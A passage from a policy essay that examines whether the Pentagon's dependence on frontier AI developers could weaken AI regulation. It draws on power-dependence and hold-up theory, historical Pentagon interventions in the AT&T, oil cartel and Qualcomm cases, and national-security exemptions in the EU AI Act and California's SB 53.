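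Some rules would improve the military's supply of AI. A duty to guard model weights against theft helps the armed forces by stopping an adversary from obtaining the same model. Competition law can preserve the number of suppliers. Dahlgren points to the "Last Supper" of 1993, a dinner at which Pentagon leaders told defence companies that budget cuts would force them to merge. Dubach writes in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, a post on a personal blog, that 51 main contractors had become five within four years. This history would give the Pentagon a reason to support a regulator that blocked mergers between AI developers.

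Developers have an incentive to describe almost any rule as a danger to defence. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* cites OpenAI's argument that copyright law should let companies train models on other people's work because national security requires it. A developer that lost access to much of its training data might produce worse models, but a copyright ruling would harm the military only through a long and uncertain chain of events. An official who hears such a claim needs to know which model the armed forces would lose, and for how long.

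### Who gives weight to the loss

The president and Congress are responsible for national defence, and voters could blame them for a failure that followed a new rule. State legislators have much less of that responsibility. Within the federal government, the Pentagon will probably care more about an interruption than the Federal Trade Commission.

Officials deciding whether to adopt a rule also need to estimate the loss it would cause. Because the companies have the expertise, officials may have to ask the developers, who want to avoid some rules, or the Pentagon, which is harmed by an interruption but gets only part of the benefit of a safer product. Both have reasons to overestimate the loss.

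### Leverage and self-restraint

A potential loss to the military could influence regulation in two ways. A developer could threaten to withhold a model or delay an upgrade unless the government abandons a rule. Or, without any threat, officials could foresee the damage and decide not to propose the rule.

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave a general account of how dependence creates power. According to Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants something that B can provide. It falls as A finds it easier to get the same thing elsewhere, after counting the costs of doing so. In his notation, the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

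P(AB) = D(BA)

He defined power as the amount of resistance that one party could overcome in the other. This power exists even if nobody uses it, and it becomes visible only when the stronger party demands something the weaker party does not want to give. The absence of threats from AI developers therefore does not show whether they have power over the Pentagon, and a theory of hidden power is hard to test.

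When two parties depend on each other, the one that needs the other less has more power. Emerson listed four ways the weaker party can reduce the imbalance: want the goods less, find another source, give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, or cut off the stronger party's alternatives. In 2026 the Pentagon used two of these against Anthropic. It brought in rival developers as other sources, and it threatened Anthropic's alternatives by trying to exclude the company from military contractors' work. Both steps reduced Anthropic's power but left the military's dependence on the AI industry unchanged.

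*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses a printing press to illustrate a form of leverage that economists call "hold-up". A publisher agrees to rent the press for $5,500 a day, and the only other local publisher would pay $3,500. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can cut its payment to just above $3,500, because the owner has no better offer nearby and would earn even less by moving the press. The owner then loses almost $2,000 a day that the publisher had promised to pay.

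The owner can do the same to the publisher. If no other press is quickly available, the owner can pretend that the machine has broken down or needs expensive maintenance and demand a higher rent. A threat to remove the press can work even if removing it would break the contract, because a newspaper would lose heavily while waiting for a court to rule. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspapers usually own their presses while book publishers, who can wait for another printer, usually do not. Similarly, a unit that uses a model to sort intelligence during a war is much more vulnerable to this kind of pressure than an office that uses one to draft job descriptions.

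Such problems can arise even if the buyer chose from many suppliers at the start. The economist Oliver Williamson described this in *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975). Several companies compete for a contract, but after it is awarded, the buyer and the winner adapt to each other and the losers are no longer equally good alternatives. The Pentagon, too, went from four developers under contract to a single one on its classified networks.

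Klein and colleagues discuss two main remedies. The buyer can own the asset, which for the Pentagon would mean training its own model, or it can sign a long-term contract. A contract may work because courts enforce it, or because the supplier fears losing future business. That fear puts little pressure on a developer that earns nearly all its money from civilians. McNaugher (1980), in *Business and Bureaucracy*, made a similar point about older defence suppliers. The political scientist Charles Lindblom had proposed that governments could buy more control over companies by guaranteeing their profits, as the Pentagon did with arms manufacturers. McNaugher replied that many of those manufacturers accepted control because they had no other customers. Some smaller suppliers that could sell to civilians had left the defence market, partly to escape the paperwork.

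Dubach expects AI developers to become more like arms manufacturers. He puts government work at about 5% of OpenAI's revenue and 2% of Anthropic's, compared with 92.5% of Lockheed Martin's, and argues that the AI developers' percentages will rise because military contracts are large, long and predictable. He notes that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year, up from an AI budget of $1.8 billion the year before. But the larger figure also covers autonomous systems, and developers' civilian sales have also been growing quickly. If Dubach is right, developers will need the Pentagon more and have less leverage over it.

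Hold-up could weaken public regulation only if a developer demanded a change in the law instead of a higher price, which would be difficult. The Pentagon cannot repeal a safety law, so the developer would have to use its military customer to pressure Congress or a civilian agency. A rival might take the contract. The threat would also work slowly, because models already installed on military networks would keep running. If the rule applied to every developer, one company's threat would have little effect unless the others joined in, which is unlikely because they disagree about regulation.

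In the 2026 dispute, Anthropic was trying to keep restrictions on its model, so the dispute does not show a developer using leverage against a law. OpenAI is a closer example. According to the AI Now Institute, it threatened to relocate its business if the US government did not give it enough support. But that threat concerned the company's investment in the country, not its supply of models to the armed forces.

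Evidence from other industries also suggests that suppliers may not exploit a buyer's dependence. In a study of dependence between organisations that built on Emerson's work, Gulati and Sytch (2007) found that a supplier's advantage had no effect on performance. This is only weak evidence about regulation, because a supplier could win political favours without affecting performance.

Officials can restrain themselves without any of this coordination. Lindblom described such self-restraint in *Politics and Markets* (1977), where he argued that business has a "privileged position" in market economies. Blokland explains in *Politics is no Match for Business* that Lindblom's argument begins with the fact that companies control jobs, prices and growth. A government that lets these decline may lose power, but it cannot simply order companies to invest. It has to encourage them, so it considers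 their interests before it acts. In Lindblom's words, an official who understands the job "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured" to do this.

The same reasoning applies if companies control part of a country's defence. An official who thinks a licensing law might delay the next model may hesitate to support it, even if OpenAI never lobbies against it. But the comparison with jobs is imperfect, because governments have more power to give companies orders when defence is at stake, as under the Defense Production Act. Officials who can compel a company to supply the military have less reason to offer it weak rules in return for its cooperation.

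Lindblom did not believe that companies always got what they wanted. Blokland's example is the electric car factory that Tesla built in the German state of Brandenburg. State ministers were delighted with the project and called it a unique economic opportunity. Tesla had planned to start production in July 2021, but at the start of 2022 it was still waiting for a final permit because of environmental tests and objections from citizens' groups. Separate procedures can still bind a company even when the government badly wants its product.

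Leverage and self-restraint would leave different evidence. A developer's threat may appear in letters, testimony or leaked negotiations, and any concession should match what the developer asked for. Self-restraint by officials could weaken even a rule that a military supplier supports. If Congress rejected mandatory testing because it feared delays to military models, Anthropic's leverage could not explain the decision, since Anthropic wants such testing. Other companies' lobbying or worry about China still could. The best evidence of self-restraint would be internal documents showing that officials dropped or softened a rule because of its effect on military supply. Without them, researchers can't tell whether a rule was never proposed for this reason or because nobody wanted it.

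When the whole industry is involved, self-restraint by officials is more plausible than a threat from developers. Rival developers would have to act together to threaten the state, but officials can foresee a loss without the developers doing anything. Self-restraint is also harder to prevent. The Pentagon can weaken one company's threat by signing a contract with its competitor, but officials may still fear a rule that would stop both companies.

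### Weighing a rule against its defence cost

A simple formula shows how the premises combine. It is an illustration, and governments do not calculate the cost of AI rules this way:

defence cost of a rule = w × p × L × T

The chance that the rule interrupts supply is p, the military loss per month of interruption is L, and the number of months until a substitute works is T. The weight w is how much officials care about military losses relative to public benefits, so w = 1 means they count both equally. They adopt the rule if its public benefit, B, is greater than the expected military loss multiplied by w.

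Suppose B = 10, w = 1, p = 0.2 and L = 10. If a substitute takes seven months, the defence cost is 1 × 0.2 × 10 × 7 = 14, and officials reject the rule. If a substitute takes one month, the cost is 2, and they adopt it. The cost equals B at five months. The danger to the public and the benefit of the rule are the same in both cases, and only the military's ability to replace its supplier differs.

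The other variables matter just as much. An incident-reporting duty with a 1% chance of interrupting supply would carry an expected military loss of only 0.7, even if a substitute took seven months. A legislature that gave military losses half the weight would count the original rule's expected loss as 7 and adopt the rule.

A second supplier shortens T only if it can keep supplying during the interruption. Suppose a proposed law has the same 20% chance of interrupting supply, but the interruption would stop every frontier developer for a year. T would be 12 months whether the Pentagon had contracts with two companies or five, because they would all stop at once, and the defence cost would be 24. Only a substitute outside the law's scope could reduce that cost, such as a government model, an open-weight model the Pentagon had already downloaded, or staff who could still do the work by hand.

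Licensing is less severe, even though it also applies to every developer. If a regulator rejects one company's model for a fault in that model, others that have passed remain available, and T could still be one month. The military loses its substitutes only if the same problem stops them all, for example if no current model can pass a required test. Having several suppliers therefore protects the military against a single refusal but not against a general pause.

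The formula also assumes the same loss for every month of interruption, which would not be true of a pause on new models. Suppose such a pause is certain, so p = 1, and the monthly loss starts at zero and rises steadily by 0.5 a month as installed models become outdated. The total loss after T months is then 0.25 × T², which is 9 after six months and 36 after a year. With B still at 10, officials would accept the six-month pause and reject the year-long one. B would probably also rise with the length of the pause, but it would have to quadruple between six months and a year to grow as fast as the loss.

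Mistaken forecasts can also change the result. Forecasts of the time needed to certify Claude's replacement ran as high as 18 months. With p = 0.1 and the other values as before, an 18-month forecast gives a defence cost of 18, which is enough to defeat the rule. The change actually took seven months, which would give a defence cost of 7, and the rule would pass. If people who know military systems tend to overestimate how long replacement takes, governments will reject some rules that they would have accepted with accurate forecasts.

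### Who has made the argument, and who rejects it

Dahlgren gave an early statement of this reasoning in a 2024 paper. He advised the Pentagon to assess how proposed rules for the AI market would affect its suppliers, as it might assess a change to shipbuilding policy. His main concern was legislation that could limit the release of open-weight models, including a bill then before California's legislature. He argued that these models could give the Pentagon more suppliers, let it run AI securely on its own computers, and serve specialised military needs that large developers neglect.

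He emphasized maintenance most. If the Pentagon has a model's weights, several contractors can compete to update it, whereas only the developer can properly maintain a closed model. The US Army had already paid for this kind of freedom when it bought a new assault aircraft, rejecting a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because the bidder did not fully meet its requirements for a design that other companies could service.

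Dahlgren described his evidence as preliminary and asked for better estimates of costs. He did not claim that military needs should override public safety, and the kind of assessment he proposed could support regulation that keeps the market competitive. But a defence assessment covers only the military effects of a rule. If legislators receive a detailed estimate of those effects and only a vague one of the harm the rule would prevent, they may give the military loss too much weight, even without any threat from a company.

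The AI Now Institute presents similar reasoning as a warning. Its *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that talk of a race with China protects US developers from regulation, because a company can describe demands for accountability as harmful to the nation. It adds that the companies have come to seem too strategically important to fail. In material in a congressional hearing record, AI Now Institute (2025) says that policymakers increasingly treat developers as "strategic national assets", and links this to changes in competition policy, data privacy and industrial support.

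The institute's historical examples fit rivalry with China better than military dependence. It notes that opponents used the race argument against a federal data protection law, a package of competition reforms in 2022 and a proposed AI accountability law. Claude reached the armed forces only in 2024, so the Pentagon could not have feared losing it in 2022. A government can worry about falling behind China even if its military buys nothing from the developers. Dependence adds the more specific worry that a rule will take away something the armed forces already use.

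The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) gives procurement a larger role. It argues that the federal government supports the AI industry's business model by buying its products, especially for the military and surveillance, while neglecting competition law and letting AI investors shape policy from inside government. It says this creates a sense that AI is "too strategic to fail". Military purchases are too small a share of the largest developers' sales to keep them in business, but they could still protect the companies politically, because a regulator may hesitate to act against a company that supplies troops in the field.

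Other critics are more concerned about standards inside the military. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said in the institute's *The A.I. Cold War* that companies use the idea of an arms race to "avert safety and security scrutiny within military applications". Weak testing of a military system does not prove that civilian rules are weak, but it could affect civilians if a developer's lower standards for military work spread to the products it sells to everyone.

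Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects the idea that security requires weaker rules, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that governments have accepted it out of fear that a rival will dominate AI. In his view, a race without safeguards endangers every country, and national security requires stronger regulation. If he is right, officials who weaken a rule for defence are underestimating B, because a safer model also benefits the armed forces. His argument is about what governments ought to do, so it does not show that they will stop making this mistake, which he says many policymakers have made since 2022.

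In *The Big AI State*, Chen (2026) challenges the description of US policy as deregulation. He argues that the Trump administration is using state power on a large scale by reducing the risks of building data centres, opening foreign markets for American AI and buying shares in important suppliers. On this account, the companies remain under the state's influence, and a theory that predicts only a weaker government misses much of current US policy.

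But heavy intervention can include weaker protection for the public. Chen reports that the administration sees a shortage of data centres as a threat to national and economic security. The administration has ordered agencies to exempt more data centre projects from environmental review, which gives nearby residents fewer chances to object. The government became more involved in the industry and relaxed a rule that slowed it down, both to increase supply. The economic and security motives are hard to separate, so this case does not show how much the armed forces' own needs contributed.

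## Defence departments that intervened for their suppliers

A defence department can try to weaken a rule directly by asking the officials who apply it to hold back. When a regulator or prosecutor acts against a company that supplies the armed forces, the company tells its military customer what the case could disrupt, and may provide the technical arguments. The department then objects, whether by writing to the attorney general, giving a court a sworn declaration, or arguing its position in an interagency review before the president decides.

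Defence departments' interventions for their suppliers leave letters and court filings, so they are easier to study than cases where officials hold back without saying so. But if a case ends mildly after the Pentagon objects, the objection may not be the reason. The prosecutor may already have wanted to settle, or the company may have had the better legal argument.

The best-documented American examples come from antitrust law, which bans companies from monopolising markets or conspiring to fix prices. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone system, faced two antitrust suits a generation apart. The Pentagon supported the company in both, but succeeded only in the first.

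### The first AT&T suit, 1949 to 1956

The Justice Department sued AT&T and its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, in January 1949. The department wanted a court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy its equipment through competitive bidding and license its patents to anyone who applied (History of Computer Communications, *The U.S. vs. Western Union [sic] Lawsuit*).

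At the time, AT&T was building missiles and managing Sandia National Laboratories, which worked on nuclear weapons, and it was about to receive a major contract for SAGE, a computerised air defence system. The company persuaded the Pentagon that breaking up Western Electric would damage this work, and defence officials lobbied Stanley Barnes, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, to drop the case.

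Defence secretaries Robert Lovett and Charles Wilson tried to dissuade the Justice Department from pursuing AT&T, according to *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983), a study by an army colonel at the National Defense University. On 10 July 1953, Wilson wrote to Attorney General Herbert Brownell, urging him to drop the antitrust suit. A judge who reviewed the episode almost 30 years later cited evidence that AT&T had prepared the letter.

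The suit ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. AT&T kept all of Western Electric. In return, it agreed to license its patents for reasonable royalties and to limit its business to regulated communications. Western Electric could make equipment only for AT&T's telephone system and the government. These limits later kept AT&T out of the computer market, but they were far milder than the break-up the government had asked for.

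The Pentagon probably contributed to this result. In 1981 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co*, noted that the decree had rested at least partly on defence considerations. But the Justice Department had other reasons to settle. The Eisenhower administration was friendlier to business than Truman's had been, and Barnes had inherited 144 antitrust cases that he wanted to resolve quickly. His department had begun private talks with AT&T before Wilson sent his letter. In meetings in April and July 1953, it told the company that it might drop its demand to separate Western Electric if the company conceded enough to save the government's face.

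Brownell himself wanted to get rid of the case, and Bolling reports that he cited the Pentagon's position in support. A defence objection is especially useful to a prosecutor who wants a respectable reason to stop. It is harder to tell how much the Pentagon slowed the suit, since the Justice Department had been short of money and staff from the start.

### The second AT&T suit, 1974 to 1984

In November 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again, this time accusing it of using its control of local telephone networks to shut out competitors. One was MCI, a long-distance carrier whose customers had to dial 22 digits to make a call.

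Caspar Weinberger became defence secretary in January 1981, when the Justice Department and AT&T were discussing a settlement of the department's antitrust suit. On 21 February he wrote to the attorney general that control of the country's strategic weapons depended heavily on AT&T's network, and that the Justice Department should not accept any break-up that disrupted the network. He then told a Senate committee that he wanted the suit dismissed. On 8 April his deputy, Frank Carlucci, wrote to William Baxter, the new head of the antitrust division, with the same request.

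Baxter refused. The decision was largely his because the attorney general and his deputy had both withdrawn from the case over past connections with AT&T. Baxter told reporters that he took the Pentagon's view seriously but did not "intend to fold up my tent and go away". A day later he said the government could probably both enforce antitrust law and protect defence communications.

In June the Pentagon sent the Justice Department a longer study, which argued that AT&T could restore service quickly in an emergency because one company planned and managed the whole network. If separate companies ran the local and long-distance parts, the study argued, nobody would have the authority or the incentive to plan for both. It predicted a serious short-term effect on the network and a "lethal long-term effect", and said no contract could make up for the loss.

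AT&T's lawyers obtained the Pentagon's study and offered it as evidence. Judge Harold Greene held a hearing on how it had been produced. He found that AT&T's staff had attended at least three meetings, supplied a box of materials and given their opinions on what a break-up would do, though they had not drafted the study. The Pentagon had relied on AT&T for almost all the technical content. Nobody at the Defense Communications Agency, which prepared the study, seemed to have the skill to check it, and nobody more senior had seriously tried to.

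Greene still admitted the study, because the Pentagon had held the same opinion since at least 1956 and would have expressed it without AT&T's help. But he gave the study less weight than an independent one, because AT&T had an obvious interest in its conclusions.

The Pentagon had asked for the case against AT&T to be dismissed, but on 8 January 1982 the Justice Department and the company announced a settlement that led to the largest corporate break-up in American history. AT&T would give up its 22 local telephone companies, which held about three-quarters of its assets. It would keep its long-distance business, Western Electric and its research laboratories, and could enter the computer market, from which the 1956 decree had excluded it. The company accepted partly because Congress was considering legislation that might have treated it worse. Both sides also had reason to fear Greene's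 verdict.

### Why the second intervention failed

The Pentagon needed AT&T at least as much in 1981 as in 1953. Bolling writes that the government depended on the telecommunications industry more than ever when AT&T was broken up. In October 1981 President Reagan said better military communications were as important as his new missiles and bombers, and the Pentagon planned to spend about $18 billion over five years to make its most critical links reliable. If the strength of the military's need decided such disputes, Weinberger would have had a better chance than Wilson of protecting AT&T.

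Baxter, however, believed in his case and had promised to "litigate it to the eyeballs", whereas Barnes had been trying to clear a backlog and Brownell had wanted a way out. No one above Baxter in the Justice Department could take part, and the Pentagon's study reached the president but did not end the suit.

The court also had a larger role, because the Tunney Act, a 1974 law, allows a judge to check whether an antitrust settlement serves the public interest. Greene invited comments under the Act and received more than 600. He also examined the history of the first suit, including the letter AT&T had apparently written for Wilson. He concluded that the past cooperation between AT&T, the Pentagon and the Justice Department gave him little confidence that they had sought only to protect the public, which made the second intervention less credible.

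Finally, the government could meet much of the military need without dropping the case. The settlement required the local companies to set up a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. The Pentagon objected in April 1982 that the proposal gave this body no defined staff, money or authority. The Justice Department gave the objection about a third of a page in a 142-page response, but Greene said there were legitimate concerns about the body's resources, funding and power to instruct the local companies. He said he would examine them when AT&T submitted its break-up plan.

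Other arrangements filled some of the remaining gaps. In April 1983 the Federal Communications Commission, the telephone regulator, granted a waiver that let government agencies rely on AT&T's integrated service in emergencies until the break-up took effect. From 1984 the regional telephone companies jointly owned an engineering organisation, Bellcore, which acted as their point of contact. Government and industry staff worked together in a new national coordinating centre.

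These measures cost money, and the Pentagon had to deal with several suppliers and hire people for work AT&T had done for it. Bolling's book appeared just before the break-up, too early to show whether the long-term damage was as bad as the Pentagon had predicted. In the foreword, the general who ran the National Defense University took a considerably milder view than "lethal". He accepted that the break-up weakened the national network but suggested that competition could eventually make strategic communications better than before.

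### The oil cartel case, 1952 to 1968

In the oil cartel case the government depended on a whole industry, rather than on one supplier as in the AT&T suits, and the intervention had a clearer effect.

In October 1951 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finished a draft report on the world oil market. They found that seven companies, most of them American, controlled most of the oil outside the United States, along with its refining and transport. The State Department warned that publication could harm American aims in the Middle East, and Truman asked the commission to hold the report back, according to the FTC's account. A Senate committee published an edited version in August 1952. By then Truman had ordered a grand jury investigation, the first step towards criminal charges, and the government had begun demanding documents from 21 oil companies.

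The National Security Council asked both sides of the government for their views. In a secret report of 6 January 1953, *Security and International Issues Arising From the Current Situation in Petroleum*, the Departments of State, Defense and the Interior described oil as vital to every military operation. Petroleum had made up 60% of the tonnage the United States shipped overseas in the Second World War. In another major war, the country and its allies would need foreign oil. American and British companies produced nearly all the oil in Venezuela and in the Middle East outside Iran.

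The departments feared a trial's effect on foreign opinion, but did not argue that it would stop the companies from pumping oil. If the American government called the companies criminals, Venezuela or an Arab state might find it easier to nationalise their oilfields, as Iran had recently done, and the Soviet Union would gain propaganda. State and Defense therefore recommended ending the grand jury investigation. A civil suit would attract less publicity and could end in a negotiated settlement. The Interior Department agreed with the analysis but took no position on the recommendations.

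The Justice Department replied in *The Grand Jury Investigation of the International Oil Cartel* that the cartel was itself a threat to national security. It accused the companies of colluding on bids to supply the armed forces abroad, and said the Pentagon had passed on evidence of this. At least three of the companies had also overcharged the American foreign aid agency by about $70 million over some three years. By agreeing to limit competition, the companies had discouraged drilling at home and left the country more dependent on foreign oil that an enemy could cut off. The department estimated that a criminal case would take 12 to 15 months and a civil case four to six years.

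The Pentagon asked for lenient treatment of companies it had reason to think were overcharging it. A military customer can lose from weak enforcement as well as strict enforcement, but it may choose to overpay for oil rather than risk having none.

Truman decided six days after the date of the joint report and a week before he left office. In his *Letter to the Attorney General on the Grand Jury Investigation* (1953), he wrote that a civil case might serve national security better than a criminal one. His condition was that the companies agree to produce the documents a court had already ordered them to hand over.

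The civil case lasted until 1968, far longer than the Justice Department had estimated, and ended without a trial. The change to a civil case also narrowed what the government attacked. According to Kaufman's *Oil and Antitrust* (1977), prosecutors began with the companies' joint production of oil and finished with suits over marketing and pricing, some of which they settled. Kaufman concludes that they went after the tail of the "energy tiger" and left its head and body alone. His notes cite a November 1960 letter in which a vice admiral gave the Pentagon's agreement to a proposed settlement, which suggests that prosecutors were still consulting the military seven years after Truman's decision.

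There is good evidence that security arguments changed the government's course. Truman had started the criminal investigation himself, then followed the main part of a written recommendation to end it, for the reason stated there. It is less clear how much the Pentagon's own needs mattered. A State Department memo of December 1952, *Anti-Trust Oil Case*, shows that the department's economic officials already unanimously wanted to end the criminal proceedings, and most of the joint report concerns diplomacy. Truman might have made the same decision even if the Defense Department had not signed the report.

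### FTC v. Qualcomm, 2019 to 2020

The most recent of these antitrust cases involved Qualcomm, an American company that sells modem chips for mobile phones and owns many of the patents that phone networks rely on. The Federal Trade Commission accused it of using those patents to overcharge phone makers and weaken rival chip makers. In May 2019 a federal judge in California agreed. She ordered Qualcomm to license its patents to rivals, to stop requiring phone makers to buy a patent licence before it would sell them chips, and to renegotiate existing contracts.

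Qualcomm asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to suspend parts of the order during its appeal. The Justice Department supported the company against the commission in the *United States' Statement of Interest Concerning Qualcomm's Motion for Partial Stay* (2019). The department attached sworn declarations from Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition, and Max Everett, the Energy Department's chief information officer.

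Lord gave two reasons for concern. Qualcomm supplied the armed forces directly and was the only source for some classified projects, so any interruption could harm national security. It also led American work on 5G, the next generation of wireless networks, and the Pentagon could not replace it in that role in the short term. If the company lost licence income, it would spend less on research and have less influence over technical standards. Chinese companies such as Huawei might then shape the standards, increasing the risk of espionage. Everett added that the Energy Department used Qualcomm's chips in systems that protected its sites and in emergency communication devices.

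The order left Qualcomm free to sell to the government. The danger Lord described was mostly indirect. Lower licence income could reduce Qualcomm's research, which could weaken its influence over standards and make espionage easier. Lord did not estimate how much income Qualcomm would lose or how much research it would cut, and the same argument would apply to nearly any expensive rule for a leading technology company.

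Qualcomm immediately used the declarations in its *Reply in Support of Motion for Partial Stay of Injunction Pending Appeal* (2019), telling the court that two federal departments had warned of irreparable damage to national security. It is unclear whether the company had asked for their help.

The appeals court granted the suspension in *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Incorporated* (August 2019). The judges began with antitrust law and found serious doubts about whether Qualcomm had any duty to license its rivals. They then found that the company could not easily undo new contracts if it later won. They mentioned the two departments only when they weighed the public interest, as a sign that the government was divided. The declarations therefore helped, but the judges had other grounds that might have been enough on their own.

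A different panel of the same court reversed the original judgment a year later, in an opinion by Judge Consuelo Callahan (2020), *FTC v. Qualcomm*. The panel held that Qualcomm's refusal to license rival chip makers did not break antitrust law. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *No License, No Chips, No Problem* that the opinion never explicitly cites the Justice Department's brief, although it takes a similar view of patents. The court's reasoning does not require a national security argument, so there is little basis for crediting the Pentagon with the result.

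The intervention did affect the order during the appeal, since it supported a suspension that lasted until the reversal. Such a delay can help a company even if it eventually loses, because in a fast-moving market a rule that takes effect a year late may apply to products that customers have stopped buying.

### Perchlorate and PFAS

The armed forces have also resisted rules on chemicals they use. These disputes differ from the antitrust cases because the Pentagon is a polluter as well as a customer. It wants both to keep its supplies and to avoid paying to clean up its bases.

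Perchlorate, an ingredient of solid rocket fuel, can interfere with the thyroid gland. In 2002 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drafted an assessment that proposed a safe dose equivalent to about one part per billion in drinking water. The Pentagon, NASA and the Energy Department disputed the science, and the government asked the National Academies to review it. In 2005 a committee of the academies recommended a dose more than 20 times higher, which the EPA adopted. The EPA decided in 2011 to set a national limit and reversed that decision in 2020, but a federal appeals court overturned the reversal in 2023.

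The military's objections helped bring about the 2005 review and so contributed to a weaker standard. But an expert committee chose the new figure on scientific grounds, and the Pentagon may have been right that the EPA's draft was too strict. The later delays also had other causes, including changes of administration and disagreement about how many people drank contaminated water.

PFAS are a large family of long-lasting chemicals, some of which damage health. In August 2023 the Pentagon responded to a request from Congress with its *Report on Critical Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substance Uses*. Officials wrote that the military relies on PFAS in products such as semiconductors, batteries and aircraft, often without a ready substitute, and that overly broad restrictions would harm national security. They were also concerned that the Pentagon might not know a component contained PFAS until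 its manufacturer stopped making it.

The Pentagon's report gave manufacturers an official list of military uses of PFAS to cite when they ask for exemptions. The list could also help a regulator write a narrow exemption for those uses and restrict the rest. There is no clear evidence that the report caused the government to abandon a particular restriction. The EPA set drinking-water limits for several PFAS in April 2024, but this does not show that it had ignored the Pentagon, because the limits do not ban the chemicals' use in semiconductors or aircraft.

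### Has the Pentagon intervened for AI developers?

The Pentagon is not known to have intervened for a frontier developer as it did for AT&T or Qualcomm. Nobody has shown that an objection about military supply changed SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, or the proposals for a federal law that would override state AI laws. The same is true of the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 and the legislation that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in November. Defence officials may have commented on some of these in public or in private.

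Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 was unrelated to the Pentagon. He wrote that the bill singled out the largest models without considering whether anyone was using them in risky settings. Dahlgren had raised the bill's possible effects on the Pentagon's suppliers that year, but he was writing for a think tank. In late 2025, Republican leaders in the House tried and failed to attach an override of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Legislators often add unrelated measures to that bill because Congress has to pass it every year, so their choice of it is not evidence that the Pentagon asked for the override.

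The lack of a documented intervention is only weak evidence that none took place. The reports on the oil cartel were secret, and Weinberger's letter was private. Seven weeks after Weinberger sent it to Baxter's department, Baxter told reporters he had not known of it. The Pentagon's role in the AT&T suits became known in detail because AT&T produced the 1981 study in open court and Greene then investigated it. If officials quietly drop a bill during an interagency review, no judge has a reason to ask who wrote the objections.

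The Pentagon would also struggle to argue in court that the country's defence depended on leaving Anthropic unregulated, because it spent much of 2026 arguing that the company was a security risk. It has no such difficulty with OpenAI, Google or xAI. If a rule applied to all frontier developers, officials could defend the industry without naming any company, as the Defense Department did for oil in 1953.

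A Pentagon objection to an AI rule would probably resemble Lord's declaration more than Weinberger's letter. Weinberger could point to a network that carried military orders and would soon have several owners. Most AI rules under discussion would leave the models on military networks running, so the Pentagon would have to argue that costs or delays might weaken American developers and help China. Courts and regulators would find that claim hard to test, but they could still ask, as Greene did, who had supplied the technical evidence and whether anyone in the government had checked it.

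## Exemptions in AI law and leniency in enforcement

A defence department has no need to lobby against an AI law that exempts military work or is not enforced against its suppliers. In both cases the law remains in place but has less effect. An exemption is visible in the text of the law, whereas lenient enforcement is harder to detect because an agency that decides not to punish a supplier seldom has to explain its decision.

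### The European exemptions

The EU's AI Act has the best-known national security exemption. The act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to *Article 2*, the law firm Mishcon's copy of the provision. The exemption applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor, and whether or not the system has been modified. According to an EU document hosted by EU Monitor, it also covers output used in the EU only for national security. A European ministry could therefore read intelligence summaries from a model running in Virginia without bringing that model under the act.

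Mishcon's *Recital 24*, from the act's explanatory preamble, explains that the act leaves out defence because public international law already governs military action and the EU's legislators thought it the more appropriate framework. The recital also limits the exemption. If a company sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, the act still covers the system and the company must comply, although the army's own use remains exempt.

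The exemption also refers only to AI systems, not to general-purpose models, which have their own part of the act. A system is a finished product, such as a chat assistant or a targeting program, and the model is a component inside it. A developer that offers a model to European businesses therefore has to document and test it even if an army is also a customer. The text is less clear about a model offered only to armed forces, but few companies could afford to train one without civilian buyers.

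Negotiators settled the wording of the AI Act's national security exemption in the last stage of talks. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that the exemption contradicts earlier rulings of the EU's highest court. In the *Privacy International* case of 2020, for example, the court held that a state's own national security activities could fall outside EU law, but that EU law still applied when the state made telephone companies hand over data. The AI Act gives companies the same exemption as states, so a future ruling might narrow it.

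The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3(2), a state does not have to apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", provided that the activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 3(4) excludes national defence without any such conditions.

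The convention's "related to" is much broader than the EU's "exclusively". A government could argue that a civilian product is related to national security because its intelligence agency also uses it. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption" and notes that, according to the explanatory report, it applies to every type of organisation. "Blanket exemption" describes the defence clause better, since Article 3(2) still lets a state apply the convention to national security work. Neither clause relieves frontier developers of many duties, because the convention lets each state decide how to deal with private companies and largely leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use.

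Neither European exemption is good evidence that dependence on AI developers weakened the law. The European Commission (2025) explains that the convention leaves out defence because the Council of Europe's 1949 Statute does. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act excluded purely military AI in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Governments commonly exempt their armed forces from civilian rules, whether or not they need a particular supplier.

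### American laws and bills

California's SB 53 has no general exemption for companies that supply the military. Its main concession is that its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists this exclusion among several exemptions added by amendment. Legislators may have had to include it, because under the US Constitution a state cannot regulate the federal government's own operations.

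The definition affects what a developer has to report. According to the text in AGORA, one of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 is harm from a catastrophic risk. If the Pentagon lawfully used a model in an operation that killed 60 people, the developer would not have to report those deaths as harm of this kind. It would still have to report a loss of control that killed or injured someone, even on a military network. But it might never learn of one, since a developer cannot see what its model does on a classified network.

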